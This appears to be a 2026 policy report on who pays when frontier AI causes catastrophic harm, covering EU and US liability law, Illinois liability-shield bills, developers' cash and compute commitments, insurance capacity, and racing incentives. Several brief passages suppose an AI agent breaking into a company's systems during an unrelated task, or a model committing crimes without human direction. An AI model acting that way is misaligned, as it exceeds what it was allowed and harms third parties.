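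The European Union will soon give victims of AI products a better claim than most Americans have. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't use a contract to escape the directive, and if its product was defective, it owes the same amount even when a third party contributed to the damage.

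Under the directive, individuals harmed by the blackout could claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but businesses couldn't, and neither could people whose only loss is financial. Courts would also have to decide whether a model that helps a criminal attack a stranger is "defective", which could be as difficult as the American dispute about breach.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate, including over who pays for harm that a model causes during testing, before it goes on sale.

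American states have mostly moved away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, after which state bills concentrated on requiring developers to publish their safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue.

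These penalties are tiny compared with the harm in the running example, where $1 million is a millionth of the damage. They punish developers for breaking publishing and reporting rules, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so they weren't meant to equal the cost of a catastrophe. The two laws might do more to make developers careful by helping plaintiffs. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, the victims' lawyers can argue that it failed to meet its own written standard.

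The state laws also do little about harm spread across many incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws define a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident", whereas a federal draft called the Great American AI Act leaves out that condition. A million small frauds might therefore count as a catastrophic risk under the federal draft but not under the state laws.

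Members of Congress have proposed changing liability law. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill in the current U.S. Congress, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A separate part of the bill covers contracts that unfairly limit liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm.

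The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House released as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help a company if an AI agent broke into its systems while doing an innocent task for someone else. It might not help the victims of the blackout, because the attacker intended what the model did. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

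### Developers and liability shields

At least one frontier developer has backed a bill that would have limited its liability for a catastrophe. In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced that February. PPC Land described OpenAI's support as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

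The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

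Developers now face liability mainly for ordinary carelessness, and the bill would therefore remove that liability for many of the worst disasters. It might not protect the developer in the blackout case, because a human attacker directed the model. If the attacker had given an AI agent a goal and left it to work alone, the bill could protect the developer. This distinction is odd, because a developer is more clearly responsible for what a model does by itself than for what a criminal makes it do.

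OpenAI argued that bills of this kind focus on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and that they help avoid inconsistent state rules. The bill reflects that concern about inconsistency, as it would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A developer with a suitable protocol could also meet the bill's conditions by agreeing to follow certain European Union safety requirements or to let a federal agency test its models.

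There is a reasonable case for some shield of this type, because it works like a negligence rule whose standard is known in advance. A careful company need not fear that a jury will blame it anyway. But the result depends on how demanding the standard is, and under SB 3444 the developer would largely write its own. Suppose a company that could lose $400 billion in court adopts a protocol that costs $0.2 billion. It has no legal reason to spend more, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.67%, compared with 0.05% under a well-judged negligence rule. If a catastrophe would still cost the company $200 billion in future profits despite the shield, it would spend about $0.7 billion, and the risk would be 0.25%.

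Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). That bill would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and made them liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was weak and unlikely to pass. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project as saying that 90% of people in the project's Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. A question that broad would probably attract more opposition than one describing SB 3444's conditions. In July the state enacted another law, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

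Before Illinois legislators considered a shield, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced one in Congress. Her bill, the RISE Act, would offer developers protection from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what they designed them to do (VentureBeat, 2025).

By June 2026, OpenAI had changed its public position. In its proposal for federal legislation, it accepted liability for severe harms and ruled out a blanket safe harbour, meaning a general exemption from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this the hardest part of the plan to interpret, because OpenAI stated it as a single principle and did not specify what standard a court would apply. A company could accept that principle and still favour a narrower exemption like the one in Illinois, which was conditional and did not cover reckless or intentional harm.

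## How much developers could pay: assets and insurance

The richer a developer is, the less its limited assets weaken the threat of liability, and at least one developer became far richer in 2026.

### The $20 billion test

In December 2025, Trout asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, so the test shows which developers a policy that size might help. At $10 million per life, $20 billion would compensate for 2,000 deaths, a small number compared with the catastrophes usually discussed in this debate.

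Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could comfortably have paid the damages. Each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, with revenue of about $100 million a year or less, probably could not have paid. Most of their worth lay in software, know-how and staff, who can leave. California law voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a start-up there could lose its engineers soon after a disaster.

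Trout put Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, among the start-ups that would probably go bankrupt, but thought it might manage to raise more money. OpenAI was harder to judge. Investors had valued it at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year, and after a disaster its backers might either put in more money or rush to get out.

xAI seemed safer than the other start-ups because it had a huge supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion. But Musk would have had no legal duty to pay xAI's victims, since limited liability protects rich shareholders too. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names as its owner.

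### Anthropic's result has changed

Anthropic could now pay $20 billion easily. In October 2026, it filed a registration statement, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. Using that filing, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), it held more cash at the end of June than any company except banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to other technology companies.

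Together these come to about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever the company has spent since June. A $20 billion judgment would take 8% of that. It would also be slightly more than one quarter's revenue, which was $17.0 billion from July to September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The table compares the main developers. Anthropic's figures are from late 2026. The other companies' market values and revenues are from mid-2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what most of those companies could pay.

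| Developer | Rich parent | Cash | Market value | Revenue | Could it pay $20 billion? | Could it pay $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | About $249 billion | About $2.2 trillion | $17.0 billion a quarter | Yes | About a quarter of it from cash |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | More than Anthropic had in June 2026 | Trillions | Hundreds of billions a year | Yes, if Alphabet pays | Only by raising money on its other businesses |
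| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Each funds its own AI work | Less than Anthropic had in June 2026 | Trillions | Hundreds of billions a year | Yes | Only by raising money on their other businesses |
| OpenAI | None | Probably under $20 billion in mid-2025 | $300 billion | $3.7 billion in 2024 | Uncertain in 2025, more likely now | Not on its 2025 figures |
| xAI | SpaceX | Unclear | $80 billion before it joined SpaceX | About $0.1 billion a year | Probably, if SpaceX pays | Unlikely |
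| Mistral, Cohere | None | Small | About $6 billion for Mistral | $0.1 billion a year or less | No | No |

OpenAI's figures are probably the most outdated. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026 relative to OpenAI and others, which suggests that OpenAI was growing quickly too.

Trout's doubts about $20 billion therefore now apply mainly to smaller developers. But Anthropic's cash would cover only about a quarter of a $1 trillion catastrophe and just over 1% of a $20 trillion one, the figure for two million deaths. No company in the table could pay $20 trillion.

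### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's cash overstates its financial strength, because the company has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Early reports disagreed on the total. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $417 billion of agreements plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

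The October filing left the total blank, so both reported totals seem to be sums that readers of the filing worked out themselves. Forlini also lists up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of data-centre rent. Adding these to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which probably explains the gap between the two reports.

Anthropic then filled in the blank with a total of $895.4 billion in its first amendment, on November 2. The second, on November 10, raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is the best figure for the company's commitments, almost all of which are for computing and related buildings and equipment.

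Most of the money isn't due soon. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. But Anthropic can't simply cancel if business turns bad, because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

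If Anthropic paid $20 billion in damages and then lost all its customers, its remaining $229 billion would cover its computing commitments until about the start of 2029. This assumes that the computing payments are spread evenly between the dates in the filing and that the company has no other spending. The damages alone wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, but losing its customers could.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. That is sensible protection against a slow market, but a disaster that made customers afraid of the product could easily push growth below that level.

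### Why market value is not money for victims

A company's market value is what investors would pay for all its shares. It depends mostly on the profits they expect, which would be much lower after a catastrophe. Anthropic's share price has already moved a great deal without one. The Associated Press reported that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week, which put the company's value under $1.5 trillion, and that by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price. That implies a company value of about $2.2 trillion.

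Some of this value could reach victims if the business survived. If a disaster halved Anthropic's value to $1.1 trillion, before counting damages, the company could raise $20 billion by selling new investors about 2% of the company. To raise $1 trillion, it would have to sell about 91%. Alternatively, a bankruptcy court could give the victims most of the shares. But if the value fell by 80%, to $440 billion, selling shares could not raise $1 trillion.

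Victims also can't seize equipment that belongs to someone else, so a developer can run a vast amount of hardware while owning little that a court could sell. According to Forkast, a news site, separate companies created for the purpose borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. It puts the debt from these arrangements at $71 billion. If Anthropic failed, the chips would still belong to those companies, and their lenders would rely on the chips for repayment. Anthropic also rents its newer data centres from partners, who provide the land, buildings and power.

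After secured lenders were paid, suppliers and victims would compete for what remained, usually on equal terms. If Anthropic failed with $249 billion and owed $1 trillion to victims and the full $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of it unsecured, each creditor would get about 20 cents on the dollar. Victims would collect $195 billion, compared with $249 billion if the suppliers had no claims. A court would probably reduce the suppliers' claims, though, because the suppliers could rent the same computers to somebody else.

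Rich investors also add little to what a developer could pay victims. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale included Google, Microsoft and chip companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, but limited liability protects them from the company's debts. Google and Microsoft are also among Anthropic's largest creditors, so they might compete with victims for its cash.

#### Parents and subsidiaries

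Limited liability protects a parent company too, because a parent is a shareholder that owns all or most of the shares. If a subsidiary causes a disaster, the victims can usually reach only the subsidiary's assets. To reach the parent's assets, they would have to show that the parent itself was careless, or persuade a court to ignore the legal separation between the two companies. Courts rarely ignore the separation unless the parent abused it, for instance by stripping the subsidiary of money while running it as one of its own departments.

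This protection is probably weak in Google DeepMind's case. Google builds DeepMind's models into its own products and sells them under its own name, so victims could sue Google for its own decisions. The protection could matter more if a large company moved its riskiest training into a small new subsidiary. The parent might choose to pay anyway to protect its reputation, but it would have less to lose than the table suggests.

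#### Who bears the owners' loss

A company's market value is a better guide to what its owners could lose than to what victims could collect. On the risk curve used throughout this report, owners with $2.2 trillion at stake would accept about a 0.023% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is lower than the 0.05% that a company bearing exactly the full harm would accept. For a $20 trillion catastrophe, the right level is 0.0025%, so the 0.023% that these owners would accept is about nine times too high.

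This assumes that the people who would lose the money also make the decisions, which is only partly true at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can choose a majority of the board. The founders own other shares and would lose a great deal if the company collapsed. The trustees would lose no money, so if they push for safety, it won't be because they fear lawsuits. Outside shareholders would bear much of the loss but have little say in the company's decisions.

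### What existing policies cover

An insurance policy could pay victims whom the developer couldn't. Trout lists three kinds that developers commonly have or might use:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay when a carelessly built AI agent gives a customer false information or writes faulty code.
- General liability insurance may pay when an AI agent inside a physical product injures someone or damages property.
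- Cyber insurance may, more unusually, pay when an AI agent creates a security hole or makes a data breach worse.

Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", the hacking losses that surprised them in the 2010s because their ordinary policies didn't exclude them. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so brokers who are told about small accidents, such as a chatbot making up answers, generally expect existing policies to pay.

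Insurance would probably cover little of the loss from a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. In the blackout example, where an attacker used a model to wreck a power company's control systems, the infrastructure exclusion would probably defeat the developer's insurance claim. If the attacker worked for a foreign government, the war exclusion might defeat it as well. An engineered epidemic doesn't clearly fit any of the three exclusions, but the policy limits would still leave nearly all of the loss uninsured.

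An insurer may pay less than a policy's total limit, because most policies also cap the payout for any one mistake. Trout gives the example of a company with a $5 million limit per claim. A data breach affects 100,000 of its customers, who file 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as one event and pays $5 million in total. A single flaw in a widely used AI model could lead to thousands of lawsuits that also count as one event.

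Insurers are also excluding AI claims that their policies might otherwise cover. Trout cites a notice that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. State regulators have approved AI exclusions, so insurers can now rule out these claims explicitly. Clear exclusions will make it easier to tell who bears the risk, but many developers and their customers will bear it themselves.

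### The most that insurers could provide

The largest liability policies Trout found, for airlines and nuclear plants, cover a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, so Trout estimates a ceiling of about $20 billion. Weil's estimate is $10 billion.

Even together, American property and liability insurers would struggle to cover a catastrophe. Their combined surplus, the money they held beyond what they expected to owe, was about $1.1 trillion. Paying for a $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of it, and insurers also need that money to back their policies on the country's cars, homes and businesses.

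Insurers promise to pay far more than they hold. Trout estimates that they collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums. If premiums are 2% to 3% of the amount insured, the policies cover $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total. Insurers can promise this much because the houses they insure don't all burn down at the same time. This would work less well for AI if thousands of businesses relied on the same model and it failed for all of them at once.

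#### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic says much the same in its registration statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company says a severe incident could cause harm that no single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage". Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) highlights its statement to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

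Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly because investors can sue over risks that a company hid. Mowshowitz dismisses most of the text in such filings as boilerplate, and thinks Anthropic played the danger down. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of what insurance is available, since Anthropic has presumably asked insurers what they would sell.

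The filing might also help victims show that misuse was foreseeable, because in it Anthropic acknowledges that its most capable models could give attackers useful help with dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurers did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was less than a tenth of Trout's ceiling, so a developer's actual cover for a given kind of claim may be far below what the market could in theory provide. However, a policy may well treat copyright claims differently from injury claims.

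Sellers also found that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to repay another party's losses without limit. These promises can cost Anthropic little in an ordinary year, but after a disaster they could add to the number of creditors, because anyone entitled to repayment would claim alongside the injured.

### What happens when a developer goes without

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, because they couldn't buy enough insurance. This is a form of self-insurance, in which a company sets aside its own money to cover losses instead of buying insurance. Anthropic has since raised enough to set aside $20 billion without difficulty.

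A company that self-insures still pays for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to prevent them. But self-insurance does not cover losses larger than the company can pay. Even the money set aside may not all reach victims, because suppliers and lenders can also claim it if it sits in the company's ordinary accounts. A separate trust for victims would protect the money better.

A self-insured company also has no insurer with a reason to check its work. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would want to see test results, ask how the developer protects its models from theft, and charge more if the answers were poor. A self-insured company's managers decide how much to set aside, and if they underestimate the danger, they will both set aside too little and spend too little on precautions.

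The running example suggests that the insurer's inspection would matter more than the price it charges. Owners who have $1 trillion to lose from a $1 trillion catastrophe, but think the danger is a tenth of its true size, spend about $0.35 billion on care, leaving a 0.5% risk. Suppose they must buy a $20 billion policy from an insurer that judges the risk correctly. A fair premium would be $100 million at that level of care, or $10 million if they reduced the risk to 0.05%. That saving is small compared with the cost of the extra care, so they raise their spending only to about $0.44 billion, and the risk falls to 0.42%.

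If the insurer's inspectors instead convinced the owners that they had misjudged the danger, the owners would spend the full $1.5 billion and the risk would fall to 0.05%. But the owners might not believe an insurer that understood the technology less well than they did. Anthropic itself has doubts about whether insurers have the expertise, which is a problem for this argument at least until insurers hire people who can evaluate frontier models.

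Other outsiders have some reason to monitor AI companies. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance for its directors and officers, which pays when someone sues them personally over how they ran the company, has become more expensive. Those insurers already charge for some of the risk managers take, though mostly the risk to shareholders. Forkast reports that Broadcom backs about $30 billion of the debt on Anthropic's leased chips, so it could lose billions if a disaster ruined Anthropic. But Broadcom helps make those chips and profits when Anthropic wants more of them, so it would be a poor choice to inspect a dangerous project that needed to be slowed down.

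## Whether competition outweighs the fear of liability

Delay may be the most expensive precaution a frontier developer can take, because rivals keep selling their models while it waits. Liability might therefore lead to plenty of testing and good security without stopping any dangerous releases.

### What a three-month delay costs

Take a developer worth $2.2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in early December 2026. It has a new model ready, and three more months of testing would lower the chance of a ruinous catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. For the owners, that is worth

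0.001 × $2,200 billion = $2.2 billion.

They have to weigh this against the profit they would lose while waiting. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45%, or about $5.2 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, and that its adjusted operating margin (a measure of profit that leaves out some costs) was 11%. If the delay cost the company one such quarter's growth, it would lose about $0.6 billion in profit at that margin. But if it still had to pay for its computers, it could lose nearly the whole $5.2 billion.

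Losing customers permanently could cost much more. If 1% of the company's future business went to rivals for good, the owners would lose $22 billion. The 1% is a guess, but it may be low. Anthropic's models had fallen behind in that quarter, and Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the company's expected value dropped by about 4% when the results came out, even though traders already knew about the problem. Other things had gone wrong too, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much value a company loses by being late.

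| Effect of waiting three months | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Expected loss the owners avoid | 2.2 |
| Expected harm avoided, if the catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage | 20 |
| Profit lost during the delay | 0.6 to 5.2 |
| Future business lost to rivals, if 1% leaves for good | 22 |

On these figures, the owners would release the model now. Ignoring the smaller loss of profit, a delay benefits them only if it lowers the chance of ruin by more percentage points than the percentage of the company's value it sacrifices. The benefit and the loss both grow in proportion to the company's value, so a richer developer has no more reason to wait. By contrast, ordinary safety spending rises as the owners have more to lose.

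The delay looks much better to everyone else. It prevents $20 billion of expected harm, and most of the $22 billion isn't lost to society, because rivals earn it instead. The main drawback for the public is a three-month wait for a better model, which could matter a good deal if the model speeds up medical research. The delay might also do little for safety if the customers moved to a less careful developer.

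### Gambles that suit only the owners

Rushing a release can look even better if it might win the whole market. Suppose a company worth $400 billion can release a model early. There is a 10% chance that this adds $1 trillion to the company's value and a 1% chance that it causes a $20 trillion catastrophe. Otherwise nothing changes. The owners expect to gain $100 billion and lose $4 billion, so they go ahead. Society expects to lose $200 billion and gain at most $100 billion, since some of the extra trillion may come at rivals' expense.

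The owners would take this gamble at any chance of catastrophe up to 25%, whereas the public should refuse it above 0.5%. Owners with $2.2 trillion to lose would stop at about 4.5%, nine times the public's limit. A company about to run out of money has almost nothing to lose, so it would accept nearly any odds. Trout gives the example of a struggling industry whose leading firms stake everything on a risky new product to eliminate their competitors.

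Money may not be the main thing these companies are competing for. Trout says their leaders talk about building human-level AI as if whoever does it first will decide humanity's future. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who works on AI despite believing that seems unlikely to stop because of a possible lawsuit. They might even consider racing the cautious choice if someone more reckless would otherwise win.

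### Research that rivals can use

In the simplest economic models, competition doesn't affect how well companies protect strangers, provided that liability works, and Trout doesn't claim that it always makes companies careless. In a race, its effect depends on which kind of spending gives a company the biggest advantage. More data and computing power reliably improve an AI model, and OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly one and a half times its revenue. The return on research into rare disasters is less reliable.

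Rivals can also use a developer's safety research without paying for it. Suppose a new technique would cost $1 billion to develop and would save each of five developers $400 million in expected losses. The technique would save the industry $2 billion, but no single developer would spend $1 billion to save $400 million. The inventor could try to charge the others, but they can often learn the technique by reading the paper or hiring the researchers.

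Full liability wouldn't make AI companies invest enough in safety research, because even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would ignore what its research saved its rivals. More competitors can make the problem worse. A safety technique costs the same to develop however widely the company's model is used, but a company with a smaller market share benefits less from it.

Trout expects the shortage to be worst for exploratory work, such as designing AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Companies have worked hard to refine established methods, such as training models on human feedback, that also improve the product. The shortage matters less if those refinements turn out to be enough, but many researchers doubt that they will be.

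Trout considers the evidence from other industries too thin to say confidently how much competition reduces care. A 1986 study Trout cites found that firms with fewer competitors invested more in controlling pollution, but later research contradicted it.

### Accidents that hurt the whole industry

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against the entire American nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. Trout thinks a similar AI accident could damage every developer, so each will be less careful than the industry as a whole would like.

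Suppose an accident would cost the developer responsible $100 billion and each of its four rivals $50 billion in lost business. The industry would lose $300 billion, but the developer considers only its own $100 billion. On the risk curve from the running example, it accepts a 0.5% chance of the accident, while someone who owned all five companies would accept about 0.17%. Lawsuits do little to close this gap, because courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses like the rivals'.

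Nuclear companies eventually dealt with the problem by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants and gives their owners report cards. The industry's own insurer covers only the institute's members and uses its inspections to help set premiums. The institute once forced out a plant owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of companies policing each other, though it depended partly on the regulator's power to revoke licences.

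In 1975, Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents, but they didn't start policing each other until after one had happened. That is discouraging for AI, and it counts against relying only on Friedman's plan to make developers cover each other's unpaid damages. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, could become something like the nuclear institute, but Trout thinks it is still very far from that.

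### Overconfident founders and departing managers

Young companies tend to underestimate the danger, as Trout's argument about optimistic founders suggests. Experience corrects this only for frequent accidents. A developer whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers every day soon learns how often it fails, but could misjudge the odds of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe for its whole existence without finding out. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. Venture capital funds that back many start-ups also push founders towards risky bets, because the funds rely on a few enormous successes.

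Even if every developer cares only about the public, the risk that one of them releases a dangerous model grows with the number of developers. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If they make these mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is 23% with five developers and 40% with ten.

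Managers also have reason to neglect rare accidents because they will probably have left before one happens. Trout draws on the sociologist John Downer, who argues that managers who hold a post for a few years and answer for quarterly profits are badly placed to prevent disasters that may be decades away. Suppose the danger from a decision is spread evenly over 20 years. A manager who expects to leave after four counts only a fifth of it. If the owners have $1 trillion to lose, the manager acts as if they had $200 billion to lose, and the risk rises from 0.05% to 0.25%.

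This problem seems less serious for AI than for a nuclear plant. Developers replace their models every few months, so the people who approved a release may still be in charge when much of the danger from it comes. Managers who keep their shares after leaving still have something to lose. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to remain largely in control indefinitely. The problem is probably worse for models that anyone can download, which may stay in use long after the managers responsible have left.

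### Whether these problems outweigh limited assets

Trout thinks these problems, together with the race itself, matter at least as much as the limit on what a company can pay. Trout argues that a $20 billion judgment, about the most that insurers could cover, is small compared with what most of the leading developers own. Trout also argues that the usual model of a company that can't pay includes only its present assets, and leaves out its future profits and everything its leaders care about besides money.

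Anthropic's new wealth makes the first part stronger than it was when Trout wrote, but it applies only to accidents of about that size. In the running example, the answer is different for larger disasters. The owners in the table have $1 trillion to lose and think the danger is a tenth of its true size.

| What is put right | Risk if a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm | Risk if it would do $20 trillion of harm |
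|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overconfidence | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Limited assets | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Both | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

Trout is right about the $1 trillion catastrophe, because the owners could already lose the full amount, so only correcting their judgment would reduce the risk. For the $20 trillion catastrophe, the limit on their losses multiplies the risk by 20 and their overconfidence multiplies it by 10, leaving it 200 times too high. Nobody knows how overconfident developers are, and Trout doesn't try to measure any of these effects. But the limit must eventually become the larger problem as the possible harm grows, because a company's value doesn't grow with the damage it might do.

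Trout's evidence that the race is already causing neglect consists mostly of news reports. OpenAI broke up the team that was working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leading companies have reportedly rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or run them only after release. These cases show companies taking less care to save time, as the delay calculation would predict. They don't show how common this is, or whether a greater threat of liability would have prevented it.

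### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make companies more careful, because customers don't want products that fail. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a model of one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use the provider's AI in their chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays a penalty or its reputation suffers. The provider can pay for extra safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for training that helps only itself.

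In the model, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β.

Here n is the total amount of safety training behind its chatbot, a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, b is the cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. Tsoy finds that this leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. If β is 1 and five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), they do about 50% more training than this, according to the formulas. But more competitors can reduce the total amount of training. With ten such agencies instead of two, each sells less and gains less from lower costs, so the amount of training it wants falls by about a third. With enough agencies, though, the provider may do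 all the training itself, because its work benefits so many customers.

The provider may still invest too little, because it bargains with each agency over its fee and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the agencies pay a subscription and the provider receives half of what they gain. It will stop training once another dollar spent on training would bring the agencies less than two dollars. The agencies would be willing to pay for more training if they acted together, but each negotiates separately.

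Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily improve safety. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and does the same amount of safety training. If the law makes the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before, the provider and agencies have more accident costs to avoid, but they also earn less, which makes further investment less worthwhile. Safety then improves if training can prevent most of the accidents, and may get worse if it can't.

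Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the result about moving liability probably wouldn't hold for them. In the model, every company can pay what it owes, but a travel agency couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Moving that liability to a rich AI provider would therefore greatly increase the amount a company stood to lose. Tsoy also finds that agencies invest more than would be most profitable for the industry, but that may still be too little to protect the public.

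The case that safety sells is strongest for business customers, who can lose a lot of money when a model fails. Trout notes that several AI companies promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, and that insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb sell policies for AI failures, as do start-ups including Trout's own employer. Buyers can learn something about a product's quality from whether an insurer is willing to cover it. Trout thinks this market works well enough that government intervention is hard to justify.

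But these policies cover small and medium-sized accidents that hurt customers. Customers still have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only strangers.

Some customers want fewer restrictions. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute shows that a developer can lose a very large customer by insisting on limits, although it concerned permitted uses rather than accident prevention.

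### Why Anthropic won't slow down alone

Anthropic has more legal freedom than most companies to accept such losses. In its registration statement, Anthropic says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore give up some profit for safety, though the duty doesn't specify how much.

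Anthropic has nevertheless withdrawn its most costly promise, which was to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online essay, version 3.0 of the company's safety policy removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside expert review in some cases, and goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. It had already replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones in 2024, after which SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

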